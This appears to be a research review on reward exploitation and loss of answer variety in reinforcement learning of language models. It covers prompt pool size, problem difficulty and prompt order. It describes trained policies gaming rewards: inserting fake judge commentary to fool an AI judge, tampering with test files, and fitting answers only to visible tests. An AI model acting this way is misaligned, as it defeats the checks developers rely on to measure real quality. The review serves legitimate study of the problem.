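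One null hypothesis is that, at a given KL distance, independent (gold) reward does not depend on how many distinct prompts the policy trained on. Testing this would take several runs that differ only in the number of prompts, with gold reward and KL distance measured at many checkpoints. Both measurements should use the same held-out prompts, because a policy trained on 768 prompts may have moved much further on its training prompts than on others.

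No published study appears to have compared how far a reward can be pushed with prompt pools of different sizes. Gao and colleagues varied the reward model, the policy size and the KL penalty. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single gold model with the unanimous verdict of three frontier models, but its four main runs, each of five passes, differ only in which model supplies the training reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tracked both reward and true accuracy on held-out mathematics problems, but they mainly compared methods of training against an AI judge.

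Some indirect evidence favours the null hypothesis. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics with AI judges as the only source of reward. Such judges sometimes accept answers with no mathematical content, and they had first fine-tuned the model to write a few answers of this kind. In 12 of their main runs, the policy learned to exploit at least one of these flaws. The first flaw it exploited was always the one expected to produce the most rewarded answers per step, calculated by multiplying how often the starting policy wrote that kind of answer by how often the judge accepted it. Exploitation set in after the policy had collected 234 to 804 such rewards.

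If a flaw in the reward can be exploited on nearly every prompt, the model would earn rewards from it at about the same rate with 768 prompts as with 76,800, since each step samples the same number of answers. The number of rewarded samples and the KL distance would then both predict when quality starts to fall better than the number of passes. Lyu and colleagues didn't test this directly, because all their runs used pools of the same size and made about four passes.

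Some flaws work on only one prompt, as when a reward model overrates a false claim in answers to one particular question. In a single pass, the model being trained sees that question once, so it has no later chance to repeat a success. Over 100 visits, each success makes the next more likely. A small pool could therefore add failures that a large pool would not, but most of them would stay on the prompts where they arose. The null hypothesis might hold for new prompts but fail for the pool itself. Gao and colleagues similarly describe overfitting as a special case of the same problem, in which the flawed measure is the score on a finite set of samples.

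### Decline without repeated prompts

Best-of-N sampling gives the clearest evidence that quality can fall without repeated training on the same prompts, because it doesn't train the policy at all. It samples N answers from a fixed policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the question was what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and the pick from 30,000 answers was better, but average gold reward over many questions rose and then fell as N increased. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same kind of decline, which was more apparent when the reward model was trained on less data or noisier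 labels.

Reinforcement learning can also lower answer quality very quickly if the policy already exploits a flaw in the reward. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), runs of 20 rounds, with two prompts per round and eight answers per prompt, raised the share of answers that a faulty checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The policy sampled only 320 answers in each run, but more than half of its answers had exploited the checker before the run began, so it had little left to learn about the flaw.

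At the other extreme, ByteDance trained a model using millions of prompts. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes adding about five million new prompts to an original set of one million, although one figure caption gives the number of new prompts as six million. The overall test score peaked near step 3,500 and then gradually fell. A run would need about 1,700 prompts per step to get through six million by that point. With 128 per step, it would have covered only 7% of them. The peak therefore probably came before most prompts had appeared twice, and many may not have appeared at all.

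The sixfold increase in prompts brought no overall improvement either. ByteDance's smaller model, with about 25 billion parameters, scored 37.7 with both the enlarged set and the original million prompts. This result fits the null hypothesis but is poor evidence for it, because the new prompts also differed from the old ones in subject and source. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) describes a similar pattern with more than 200,000 prompts. Training reward rose steadily, but most of the improvement on other tests came early in the run.

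How long ByteDance's scores kept rising depended on where the reward came from. On tasks scored by automatic checkers, such as code that had to pass tests, scores improved throughout. Where an AI judge compared the answer with a known correct one, scores improved until about step 2,800. Where the judge could compare it only with a good answer from an earlier model, scores began to fall after about step 2,100. The groups contained different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The account of mathematics is inconsistent, with one passage describing a rise followed by a decline and another describing steady improvement.

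### Direct alignment and the first pass

*Direct alignment* methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, train the policy on a fixed set of answer pairs, making the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. They use no separate reward model and no new samples. Every pair is new during the first pass, so a decline in quality within that pass can't come from repeated data.

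In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for such a decline in three of these methods. They trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to judge how often their summaries beat human ones. They write in the abstract that quality often deteriorates before a single pass through the data is complete. In the detailed results, most runs that allowed the policy to move far from its starting point scored best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. However, the largest model showed little or no decline with one of the three methods. The researchers tested only a few evenly spaced checkpoints, so the true peaks may lie somewhat before or after the one-quarter mark.

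In ordinary reinforcement learning, quality falls because the policy finds answers that a separate reward model overrates. In direct alignment, it falls because training compares only the answers in its data and leaves the probability of all others loosely controlled. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, where two people disagree about which of the first two is better and nobody has judged the third. A policy that splits its probability equally between the first two fits the data perfectly, but so does one that always gives the third. Training can drift from one policy to the other without any change in the loss.

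Gao and colleagues' formula fit the win rates surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL distance. But a quadratic curve in d, the square root of KL distance, fit about as well as the formula. The results therefore support the rise and fall in win rate more strongly than they support the formula's logarithmic term.

### Training on the prompts that score worst

Shen and colleagues examined why five million extra prompts had not helped. The model's answers already scored above 0.5 on about 90% of these prompts, meaning they were rated better than the reference answer, which was either a correct solution or the best of several answers from an earlier model. When the researchers read the model's answers, they found that many were worse than the reference and had scored well through reward exploitation. Exploitation was more common and more severe at higher scores.

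Their remedy, called Pre-PPO after the training algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization), keeps only the new prompts on which the model scores worst. After adjusting the scores for differences between subjects, they added the lowest-scoring 10%, roughly 500,000 prompts, to the original million. Separately, they began training with coding and mathematics, where the reward was harder to exploit.

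The two changes together raised the smaller model's overall score from 37.7 to 38.8 on the main test set. On a harder set, a model with about 150 billion parameters improved from 34.0 to 35.4, and Pre-PPO alone accounted for 1.1 of those 1.4 points. Human graders also gave the new version of the larger model a higher score, 67.6 against 64.4. The overall difference was statistically significant, but of the five skills, only science and mathematics improved significantly.

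The smaller model performed about equally well with and without Pre-PPO until step 2,000. The ordinary run then levelled off, while the Pre-PPO run kept improving until step 4,000. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the results worse. Adding prompts can therefore lower quality if the policy already exploits the reward on them.

Shen and colleagues conclude that prompts that are hard for the model are less open to exploitation. Lyu and colleagues found the opposite. They saw exploitation in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, starting from models that had learned the faulty patterns, and in none on easy problems. On a hard problem, an empty answer that the judge accepts is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so GRPO gives it an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on an easy problem.

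The two results are compatible because the studies define "hard" differently. Lyu and colleagues chose problems that the starting model rarely solved, without regard to what the judge would accept. Shen and colleagues chose prompts on which the model earned little reward, which excludes any prompt where it is already exploiting the judge. The model may still find a flaw on one of these prompts later. If it does, and few other answers to that prompt are rewarded, Lyu and colleagues' result suggests that it will learn the flaw fast. The algorithms also differed. Shen and colleagues used PPO, which doesn't compare answers within a group in the same way.

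### Repeating the reward model's data

"Training for several epochs on the same data" can also refer to the reward model, which learns from comparisons before the policy starts training. Repeating those comparisons changes the reward, whereas repeating policy prompts changes how the policy explores a fixed reward.

To compare repetition with new data, Gao and colleagues trained reward models once on 2,000 comparisons, four times on the same 2,000, and once on 8,000. The average error on held-out comparisons was 0.686, 0.684 and 0.655 respectively, compared with about 0.693 for random guessing. Repetition produced only about 7% of the improvement that new data did. Four passes left the gold reward of the resulting answers unchanged, while four times as much data raised it substantially.

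Repeating the comparisons did no harm in that test, perhaps because reward models with so little data had barely begun to learn. It can do harm elsewhere. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) observe that a reward model's error on new comparisons can increase when training continues beyond one pass over the data. They explain this using an example with three possible answers, of which only the first is good. The first answer is compared with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. Human choices are noisy, so there is a 27% chance that this single comparison favours the bad third answer.

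Each further pass raises the reward model's rating of the third answer, and no other comparison lowers it, so the rating grows without limit. A policy trained on that reward will settle on the third answer regardless of how many prompts it trains on. Zhu and colleagues reduce the problem by gradually replacing the original labels with the reward model's own, less extreme predictions, so that a rare comparison can't dominate.

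### How much room does more preference data buy?

The missing formula for the amount of preference data arrived in 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in gold reward:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

K is the KL distance the policy may move, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, σ is the standard deviation of gold reward across answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes that gold rewards follow a bell curve.

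Training a model to a KL distance of K from its starting point is roughly like choosing the best of e^K answers. The highest of n draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. But M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the data provide no information about the rest. Once e^K exceeds the number of relevant answers that the comparisons cover, moving further can't reliably improve quality and may only exploit errors in the reward model.

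The allowed KL distance should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. Doubling M raises the limit by at most about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). Returns on data also diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M, where M is the amount of feedback, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. A curve based on √M explained 80.3%, and a straight line in M 57.1%, so gains did not grow in proportion to feedback. Plain log M fit almost as well as √log M, explaining 99.0%, but for the two larger reward models √log M fit better by a statistically significant margin.

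These tests used best-of-N and a related way of reweighting a fixed set of answers. The largest N, 8,192, gives a KL distance of only about 8. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL distance for the same gain, so a developer can't apply this law's limit on K directly to a training run. The experiments also didn't train a policy, so they provide no evidence about how many distinct prompts a policy needs.

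## Does a smaller pool bring reward exploitation sooner?

A smaller pool makes a model memorize answers sooner, but it is much less clear that it makes the model exploit a faulty reward sooner. In the most direct comparison, a policy trained against an AI judge on a fifth of the usual problems learned faster, but its reward on new problems rose more slowly. Experiments with a fixed pool size found that the difficulty of the problems, their order and the model's earlier training can have large effects on when exploitation begins, or whether it begins at all.

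### A toy model

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates why memorization and exploitation might respond differently to pool size. The policy has one parameter that controls a high-reward template, such as a confident closing sentence that a judge overrates on every prompt. It also has a separate parameter for each prompt, which controls a memorized answer to that prompt. Each parameter is a log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the policy writes that kind of answer. All the parameters start at −4.6, a probability of 1%.

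Every visit to any prompt raises the template's log-odds by 0.0002. The visit also raises the log-odds of that prompt's memorized answer by 0.1, and it leaves the memorized answers to other prompts unchanged. Each run makes 128 visits per step for 600 steps, or 76,800 visits in total:

| Pool size | Updates to the template | Updates to each memorized answer | Template reaches 50% | Memorized answers reach 50% |
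|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76,800 | 76,800 | 1 | Step 180 | Step 27,600, if the run lasted that long |
| 768 | 76,800 | 100 | Step 180 | Step 276 |

Cutting the pool to a hundredth of its size makes memorization a hundred times faster but does not change how quickly the model learns the template. Other step sizes would change whether memorization or exploitation came first, but not this prediction. The prediction also holds for a template that works on only a tenth of prompts. That template would get about 7,680 updates in either run if the small pool were a random sample of the large one.

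Templates like this occur in real training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept apologizing to get those scores, and training collapsed. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports policies that settled on high-scoring templates regardless of the input. The poor but high-scoring answers that ByteDance's researchers found in their model may have had a similar origin.

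### What the toy model leaves out

In the toy model, every visit strengthens the template by the same amount, even if the policy almost never writes it. Real training can reinforce only the answers the policy samples, so a common pattern grows faster than a rare one. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from a company that runs reinforcement learning for customers, demonstrates this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers asked for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one arbitrary word in each run. A word that initially appeared in 7.81% of stories reached 50% after 11 steps. A word that started at 0.31% took 45 steps, and one that started at 0.16% was just short of 50% after 100.

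The toy model also leaves out competition between the template and genuine solutions. In other runs, Prime Intellect combined the secret reward with a score for following writing instructions. Exploitation was slowest when the model could still earn more by doing the task better. With seven instructions that the model could gradually learn to follow, the word took 77 steps to reach 50% of responses. It took 47 steps when the only instruction was so easy that the model always followed it, and 38 when the model had to follow every instruction to score at all, which it almost never managed.

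Because of this competition, a small pool could either speed up or delay exploitation, since a policy masters or memorizes it sooner. If the reward adds points for style to points for correctness, then once all eight answers to a prompt are correct, their rewards differ only by the style points. GRPO then gives a large advantage to a lone answer in the style that the reward overrates, which would speed up exploitation. But if a correct answer already earns full reward and an exploit earns no more, eight correct answers all get an advantage of zero. A policy that had memorized a correct answer to that prompt would then gain nothing from the exploit there.

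### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, using a smaller, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each final answer, and the reward was the share that marked it correct. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy. They held out half the problems for testing.

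The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Accuracy on held-out problems then began to fall while reward on the same problems kept rising. The judge's verdicts also matched the answer key less and less often, which Kenton and colleagues define as reward hacking in this study.

The policy had learned to add commentary that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. This commentary appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The commentary is a clear example of a high-reward template because it can accompany any solution to any problem.

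Kenton and colleagues compared this set-up with *debate*, in which the policy also plays a critic who argues against each solution before the judge decides. The critic's reward is the share of verdicts that go against the solver. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. A policy trained with an automatic checker in place of the judge reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training with the checker.

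Debate also kept accuracy near its peak for much longer, which matters more than the two-point gain if nobody has the answers needed to choose when to stop training. In early experiments with no word limit, however, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticism. The main experiments therefore limited each criticism to between 50 and 150 words.

### The same training on a fifth of the problems

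In an appendix titled "Smaller Datasets Reward Hack Faster", Kenton and colleagues repeated the run on a random 20% of the training problems and kept every other setting the same, so by any given step the policy had trained on each problem about five times as often as in the main runs.

With the checker, training reward rose faster on the smaller pool than on the larger one, but reward and accuracy on held-out problems were lower. With the judge and no debate, training reward also rose faster, but held-out reward rose more slowly after an initial period and held-out accuracy was worse. The smaller pool widened the prompt gap a lot for the checker and only a little for the judge. Kenton and colleagues plot these curves and describe their direction but give no figures for the differences.

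The contrast between the checker and the judge fits the toy model. Memorized answers raise the reward from the checker only on problems in the pool, while a template can raise the reward from the judge on new problems too. Kenton and colleagues similarly suggest that a judge's errors may be much the same across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. But they also say they do not yet understand the difference, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

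The title's claim that exploitation came sooner is harder to assess. If the smaller pool's only effect had been to make the policy learn the template faster, held-out reward should have risen faster too. But accuracy was also worse, which lowers held-out reward. Suppose a policy trained on the full pool solves 72% of new problems, and the judge accepts 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Its average reward is 0.82. Suppose a policy trained on the small pool solves only 66%, and the judge still accepts 95% of its right answers but now accepts 55% of its wrong ones. Its average reward is 0.81, which is lower even though the judge accepts more of its wrong answers.

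Measuring the share of wrong answers to new problems that the judge accepts at each training step would settle the question. Kenton and colleagues report that the changes seen in their main experiment generally happen faster with a smaller pool, but they don't report this share. They also compare the runs by training step rather than by KL distance. A policy trained on a small pool may simply move away from its starting point faster, in which case quality could still depend only on KL distance, as the null hypothesis states.

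An exploit that transfers is harder to detect than a memorized answer because it creates little or no prompt gap. In the runs without debate, reward rose on both sets of problems while held-out accuracy fell, and the fall could be detected only by checking against the answer key. Kenton and colleagues warn that a fairly small number of exploitable prompts could have a large effect because the policy would carry what it learned there to other prompts.

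### How exploitation spreads between prompts

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to measure this spread. They collected 325 training runs on two pools of 992 and 950 programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Both pools had a deliberate flaw. In the larger pool, a program could interfere with its own testing, and in the smaller one, it could pass by fitting a few visible examples. An exploit earned the same reward as a correct solution. They defined the *onset* of exploitation as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers used the flaw.

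They then built a simulator that predicts the onset without running the language model. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that an answer is correct, exploits the flaw or does neither. In simplified form, the probabilities change after each step as follows:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

S_t is the table of probabilities for all problems at step t, B_t is the batch of answers sampled at that step, and ⊙ multiplies the tables entry by entry. The factor α strengthens or weakens tendencies that a problem already has, and β adds new ones. The simulator learns α and β from real runs. An answer to one problem can change the probabilities for every other problem. The toy model assumes that a template is fully shared, whereas the simulator estimates how strongly each problem influences the others.

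Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset for eight different training set-ups with the larger model. The simulator's average error was 11.3%. Using five real runs of each set-up to predict the other five gave an average error of 23.5%. Both methods had zero error on one set-up with a lower learning rate, probably because its runs never reached the threshold and the researchers counted the last step as the onset. Without that set-up, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%, so the simulator is still about twice as accurate.

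In the simulator, exploitation spreads from some problems much more than from others. Sampled answers to the three most influential problems either returned fixed outputs or took similar shortcuts. These answers weren't the most common kind of failure. Among answers that passed only the examples in the pool with visible examples, ordinary wrong programs were fairly common and programs with fixed outputs were much rarer, but the fixed outputs eventually dominated. The evidence for this spread is indirect because it comes from a fitted simulator. The paper shows no run with the most influential problems removed, and no simulator without links between problems.

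If influence is this uneven, a small pool makes the result depend more on which problems are drawn. Suppose ten of 992 problems are especially good at spreading exploitation. A random fifth of the pool would contain two of them on average, but about 11% of such samples would contain none. Each one included would come up five times as often as in the full pool. Averaged over many samples, the policy would visit influential problems just as often as with the full pool, but individual runs would vary more. Exploitation could therefore start unusually early or late in a single small-pool run, so one such run would be weak evidence about the effect of pool size.

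### Rollouts per prompt and prompt order

Deng and colleagues also found that raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64 could make exploitation start sooner. More rollouts make it more likely that at least one answer uses a rare exploit. If one answer in 1,000 uses it, the exploit appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 and 6.2% of groups of 64.

However, onset is measured in steps, and the runs with 64 rollouts sampled four times as many answers per step. A 64-rollout run that reached onset in half as many steps would still have sampled twice as many answers. The result therefore does not show that extra rollouts are riskier than the same number of answers spread over more steps. It fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploitation depends on how many rewarded exploits a policy has collected.

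The order of the prompts had a large effect on when exploitation began, even with the same problems. Deng and colleagues tested eight orders. Four were simple baselines: random, easiest first, most exploitable first, and most exploitable last. They designed the other four by hand and chose them with the simulator. In real training, exploitation began 96.6% later on average with the four chosen orders than with the baselines. Before it began, the chosen orders also produced slightly more answers that were correct and did not exploit the reward.

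Exploitation began earlier when the easiest problems came first than under many of the other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where few correct answers compete with an exploit. This grouping could also confound a comparison between pool sizes. At 128 prompts per step, a pool of 768 sorted by difficulty goes from easiest to hardest in six steps and then starts again. A pool of 76,800 takes 600 steps, and the policy reaches the hardest problems only near the end of that pass. Two runs with the same ordering rule may therefore reach hard problems at very different stages of training.

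### Easier problems and longer training

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) varied difficulty while keeping the pool at 992 programming problems. As in Deng and colleagues' larger pool, a program could interfere with the problems' tests. Before training, Qwen3-4B had a success rate of 20% on the hard set and 49% on the easy set. They trained it ten times on each set, with different random orders, and counted a run as exploiting the reward if exploits came to outnumber correct answers.

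Without monitoring, every run on the hard set exploited the reward, compared with 60% of runs on the easy set. On the easy set, exploitation also began about 70 steps later on average. This is probably because an exploit gets a larger advantage when few other answers to the prompt earn reward, which also explains a similar result from Lyu and colleagues.

Difficulty also affects cheating without any training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five frontier models played text-based games with built-in opportunities to cheat, and most cheated more as the games became harder. Training on hard problems may therefore start with more exploits and fewer correct answers to reinforce.

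Wong and colleagues then checked whether the easy set had only delayed exploitation. They extended its runs from 400 steps to 800, which at 16 prompts per step raised the average number of visits per problem from about 6.5 to 13. The exploitation rate on test problems hardly changed in any run, and the exploit did not emerge in runs where it had been absent at 400 steps.

This is useful evidence against the idea that repetition alone eventually leads to exploitation, but it covers few runs and few passes. Only four of the ten unmonitored runs on the easy set had avoided exploitation at step 400. If each had a 30% chance of starting to exploit the reward in the next 400 steps, there would still be a 24% chance that none of them did. Thirteen visits per problem is also far fewer than the 100 at which Tan and colleagues saw overfitting.

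An easy pool and an easy-first order can have opposite effects because the easy pool provides correct answers to compete with exploits throughout training, while the easy-first order uses up the easy prompts early. The result for easy pools also complicates comparisons with a filtered pool, since removing the prompts that a model already solves makes the pool harder on average as well as smaller. If exploitation then starts sooner, the cause may be the greater difficulty rather than the extra visits to each prompt.

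### Exploits that most models never learn

Many models never learn to exploit a flaw even after training on it for hundreds of steps. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that required combining a set of numbers to reach a target. Each model returned its solution and the file that tested it, so it could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. The researchers trained eight instruction-tuned models for five passes over 4,000 puzzles, with 32 puzzles per step.

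Only two of the eight models learned to exploit the reward, while the other six got better at the actual puzzles. All eight trained on the same pool for the same number of passes, so the difference must come from the models or from chance events during training.

A small share of cheating examples in the data used for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning had a much larger effect on one model. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models that had not exploited the reward, using 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model. About 1.2% of these examples, or roughly 190, contained cheating. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of puzzles when it gave its most probable answer. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, its exploitation rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct hardly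 cheated even when the cheating examples were included.

The behaviour also carried over to other programming tasks in a different form. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing answers that exploited the visible tests rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. The model had tampered with the testing file on the puzzles, but on HumanEval it tended to write answers that fitted only the examples it could see. A general tendency to satisfy the test, broader than a fixed phrase or format, can therefore transfer between prompts.

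How widely a tendency to exploit flaws transfers depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce exploitation with about 750 programming problems and 26 types of flaw. Qwen3 models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for them. The researchers then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. Without being told to look for flaws, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of the new cases, compared with less than 5% for Qwen3 32B. When the prompt asked for exploits, both models succeeded about 35% of the time, so a difference in ability does not explain the gap.

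Qwen3 was slow to exploit the reward in EleutherAI's experiments, but Wong and colleagues saw a Qwen3 model exploit it in every run on a hard pool of similar size. The number of flaws may explain part of the difference. Wong and colleagues used one flaw that worked on all 992 problems. If EleutherAI's 26 types of flaw were spread evenly over 750 problems, each would work on about 29. In the toy model, an exploit specific to one type would then get about a twenty-sixth as many updates as one that worked on every problem.

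Models can also learn to exploit rewards from a small pool without repeating any prompts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) deliberately trained models to do this in a single pass of 24 steps over 103 programming problems. The tests were wrong on purpose, so a correct program could fail them, and several flaws gave the models another way to score. Some of the models had also trained on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. These conditions favoured exploitation far more than an ordinary run does, which is probably why it took so few steps.

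### Isolating the effect of pool size

These experiments tested several factors separately from pool size. Wong and colleagues varied the difficulty of the problems and the length of training while keeping the number of problems fixed. Deng and colleagues varied the order, the number of rollouts and the learning rate, and Khalifa and colleagues varied the model's earlier training. Each factor had a clear effect in at least some runs, except for the length of training on easy problems. A developer who sees exploitation begin early therefore has more reason to suspect hard problems or a model that already tends to exploit tests than a small pool.

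The experiments do not separate the effect of having fewer distinct prompts from the effect of visiting each one more often. Kenton and colleagues' smaller pool had a fifth as many problems and five times as many visits per problem at any given step. Either change could explain worse results on new problems. The experiments also do not separate the effect of pool size from the effect of how fast the policy moves away from its starting point.

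Comparing the runs by number of passes as well as by number of steps would help show what exploitation depends on. If it depends on the total number of visits, it should begin at about the same step with either pool. If it depends on visits per prompt, it should begin after about the same number of passes, which take a fifth as many steps with the smaller pool.

Researchers could repeat Tan and colleagues' comparison of pool sizes, which kept the mix of difficulty the same, but use a flawed reward and put the prompts in random order. They would need many runs for each pool size, because in Deng and colleagues' data even five runs with the same settings often gave a poor estimate of the onset.

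The key measurement would be how often the policy uses an exploit, measured separately on prompts in the pool and on new prompts. If the rate on new prompts starts to rise earlier with a smaller pool, then repetition helps the policy find or strengthen templates, and the toy model is wrong.

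## Why do the model's answers become less varied?

A model trained by reinforcement learning tends to settle on one way of answering a prompt, even when several ways earn the same reward. Training reinforces only the answers the model samples, so the correct answer it already gives most often gains the most. This happens even with a flawless reward, so it is a separate problem from reward exploitation. In one run, 15 extra passes over the same mathematics problems barely changed accuracy on a single try but reduced the share of hard problems the model could solve in 256 tries. Researchers disagree about whether such a model has lost any ability.

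### Two correct answers to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, a and b, which the policy gives with probabilities π_a and π_b. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward equals the success rate V. The policy has one adjustable score, a *logit*, for each possible answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. On average, a plain policy-gradient step of size η changes the logit of answer i by

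$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\pi_i\,(r_i - V)$$

The term r_i − V compares the answer's reward with the average, and it is the same for a and b. The factor π_i appears because the policy reinforces an answer only when it samples it. Subtracting the change for b from the change for a gives

$$\Delta(z_a - z_b) = \eta\,(\pi_a - \pi_b)(1 - V)$$

The difference between the logits is the logarithm of the odds π_a/π_b, so the odds keep rising in favor of the more common answer as long as some answers are wrong. With π_a = 0.3, π_b = 0.1, V = 0.4 and a step size of 1, the difference grows by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The odds rise from 3 to 3 × e^0.12, or about 3.38.

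If the prompt has only one wrong answer, answer b at first becomes more common along with a. The step raises a from 30% to about 38% and b from 10% to about 11%, but b's share of the correct answers falls from 25% to 23%. If training continues in very small steps, the odds of a over b reach about 8 to 1 when the success rate is 90% and about 24 to 1 when it is 99%, where b makes up only 4% of the correct answers.

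Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, extend this formula to answers with any rewards and conclude that collapse onto a few answers is inevitable. That conclusion is too strong for the average update in this example, because the factor 1 − V shrinks as the policy improves. The drift therefore slows, and it would stop if every answer were correct.

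Wrong answers, by contrast, become more evenly distributed. Each wrong answer's logit falls by ηπ_iV, so the most common wrong answer's logit falls the most. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) similarly observe in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* that training concentrates probability among the correct answers but spreads it more evenly across the wrong ones.

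### Sampling noise, normalization and the KL penalty

In practice, each training step samples only a few answers, so its update differs randomly from the average update. If answers a and b start out equally likely, one will usually appear more often in a group of eight, and the update then makes that answer more likely. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) reports this effect in a small simulated policy, which started with equal probabilities and collapsed onto an arbitrary correct answer under GRPO.

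Sampling also hurts rare answers. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in only 7.7% of groups of eight. When it doesn't appear, it isn't reinforced, and its probability falls if the update strengthens other correct answers. Lochab and colleagues describe the loss as irreversible once an answer is much rarer than one in K, where K is the group size. Repeated visits to the prompt leave more room for recovery than their description suggests. An answer that stayed at 1% would still appear about eight times in 100 visits, although a correct answer with a probability of 50% would appear about 400 times.

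Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, study a simple case with several equally good answers and one bad one. They prove that without a KL penalty and with small enough steps, both GRPO and the simpler algorithm REINFORCE are certain to collapse to a single good answer. The proof assumes endless training and gives no estimate of how long collapse takes. GRPO's collapse should become very slow once the policy nearly always succeeds, because few groups then contain a wrong answer.

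GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this slowdown less pronounced. If a share μ of the group is right, each right answer gets an advantage of √((1 − μ)/μ). With large groups, the drift in the example therefore becomes

$$\Delta(z_a - z_b) = \eta\,(\pi_a - \pi_b)\sqrt{\frac{1-V}{V}}$$

At a success rate of 95%, the last factor is about 0.23, whereas the corresponding factor without normalization is 0.05.

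A KL penalty can stop the drift between equally good answers. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where π_0 is the starting model. Answers a and b have the same reward, so the exponential multiplies both by the same amount and their odds stay at 3. Dang and colleagues prove this for REINFORCE whenever training with the penalty converges. The penalty can preserve the starting model's variety among correct answers, but it can't add to it. Even this protection assumes that training finds all the correct answers. Gai and colleagues show that when rewards come from a limited sample, answers with a higher starting probability are more likely to be among those reinforced.

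The protection is also weak when one method works slightly better than another. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent concentration if the difference in reward between the best two strategies is large enough relative to β. In the formula above, a reward difference of ΔR multiplies the odds of using the better method by e^(ΔR/β). If one method succeeds one percentage point more often, a β of 0.1 increases those odds by about 10%, while a β of 0.001, which Tan and colleagues used, multiplies them by about 22,000. A real run would usually stop long before the odds changed that much.

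Huang and colleagues also saw accuracy drop abruptly late in training, in Qwen and Phi models and with five training recipes. They attribute the drop to the loss of distinct strategies. A warning signal based on how similarly the sampled answers shift the model's outputs rose before the drop, which fits their explanation, but some other instability could have caused both the rise and the drop.

### Wording, method and final answer

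Two answers can differ in wording, method or final result, and training may reduce one kind of variety without reducing the others. A mathematics problem usually has one correct result, so only wording and method can vary among correct answers. A request for a story has no single correct result, and variety of content matters most.

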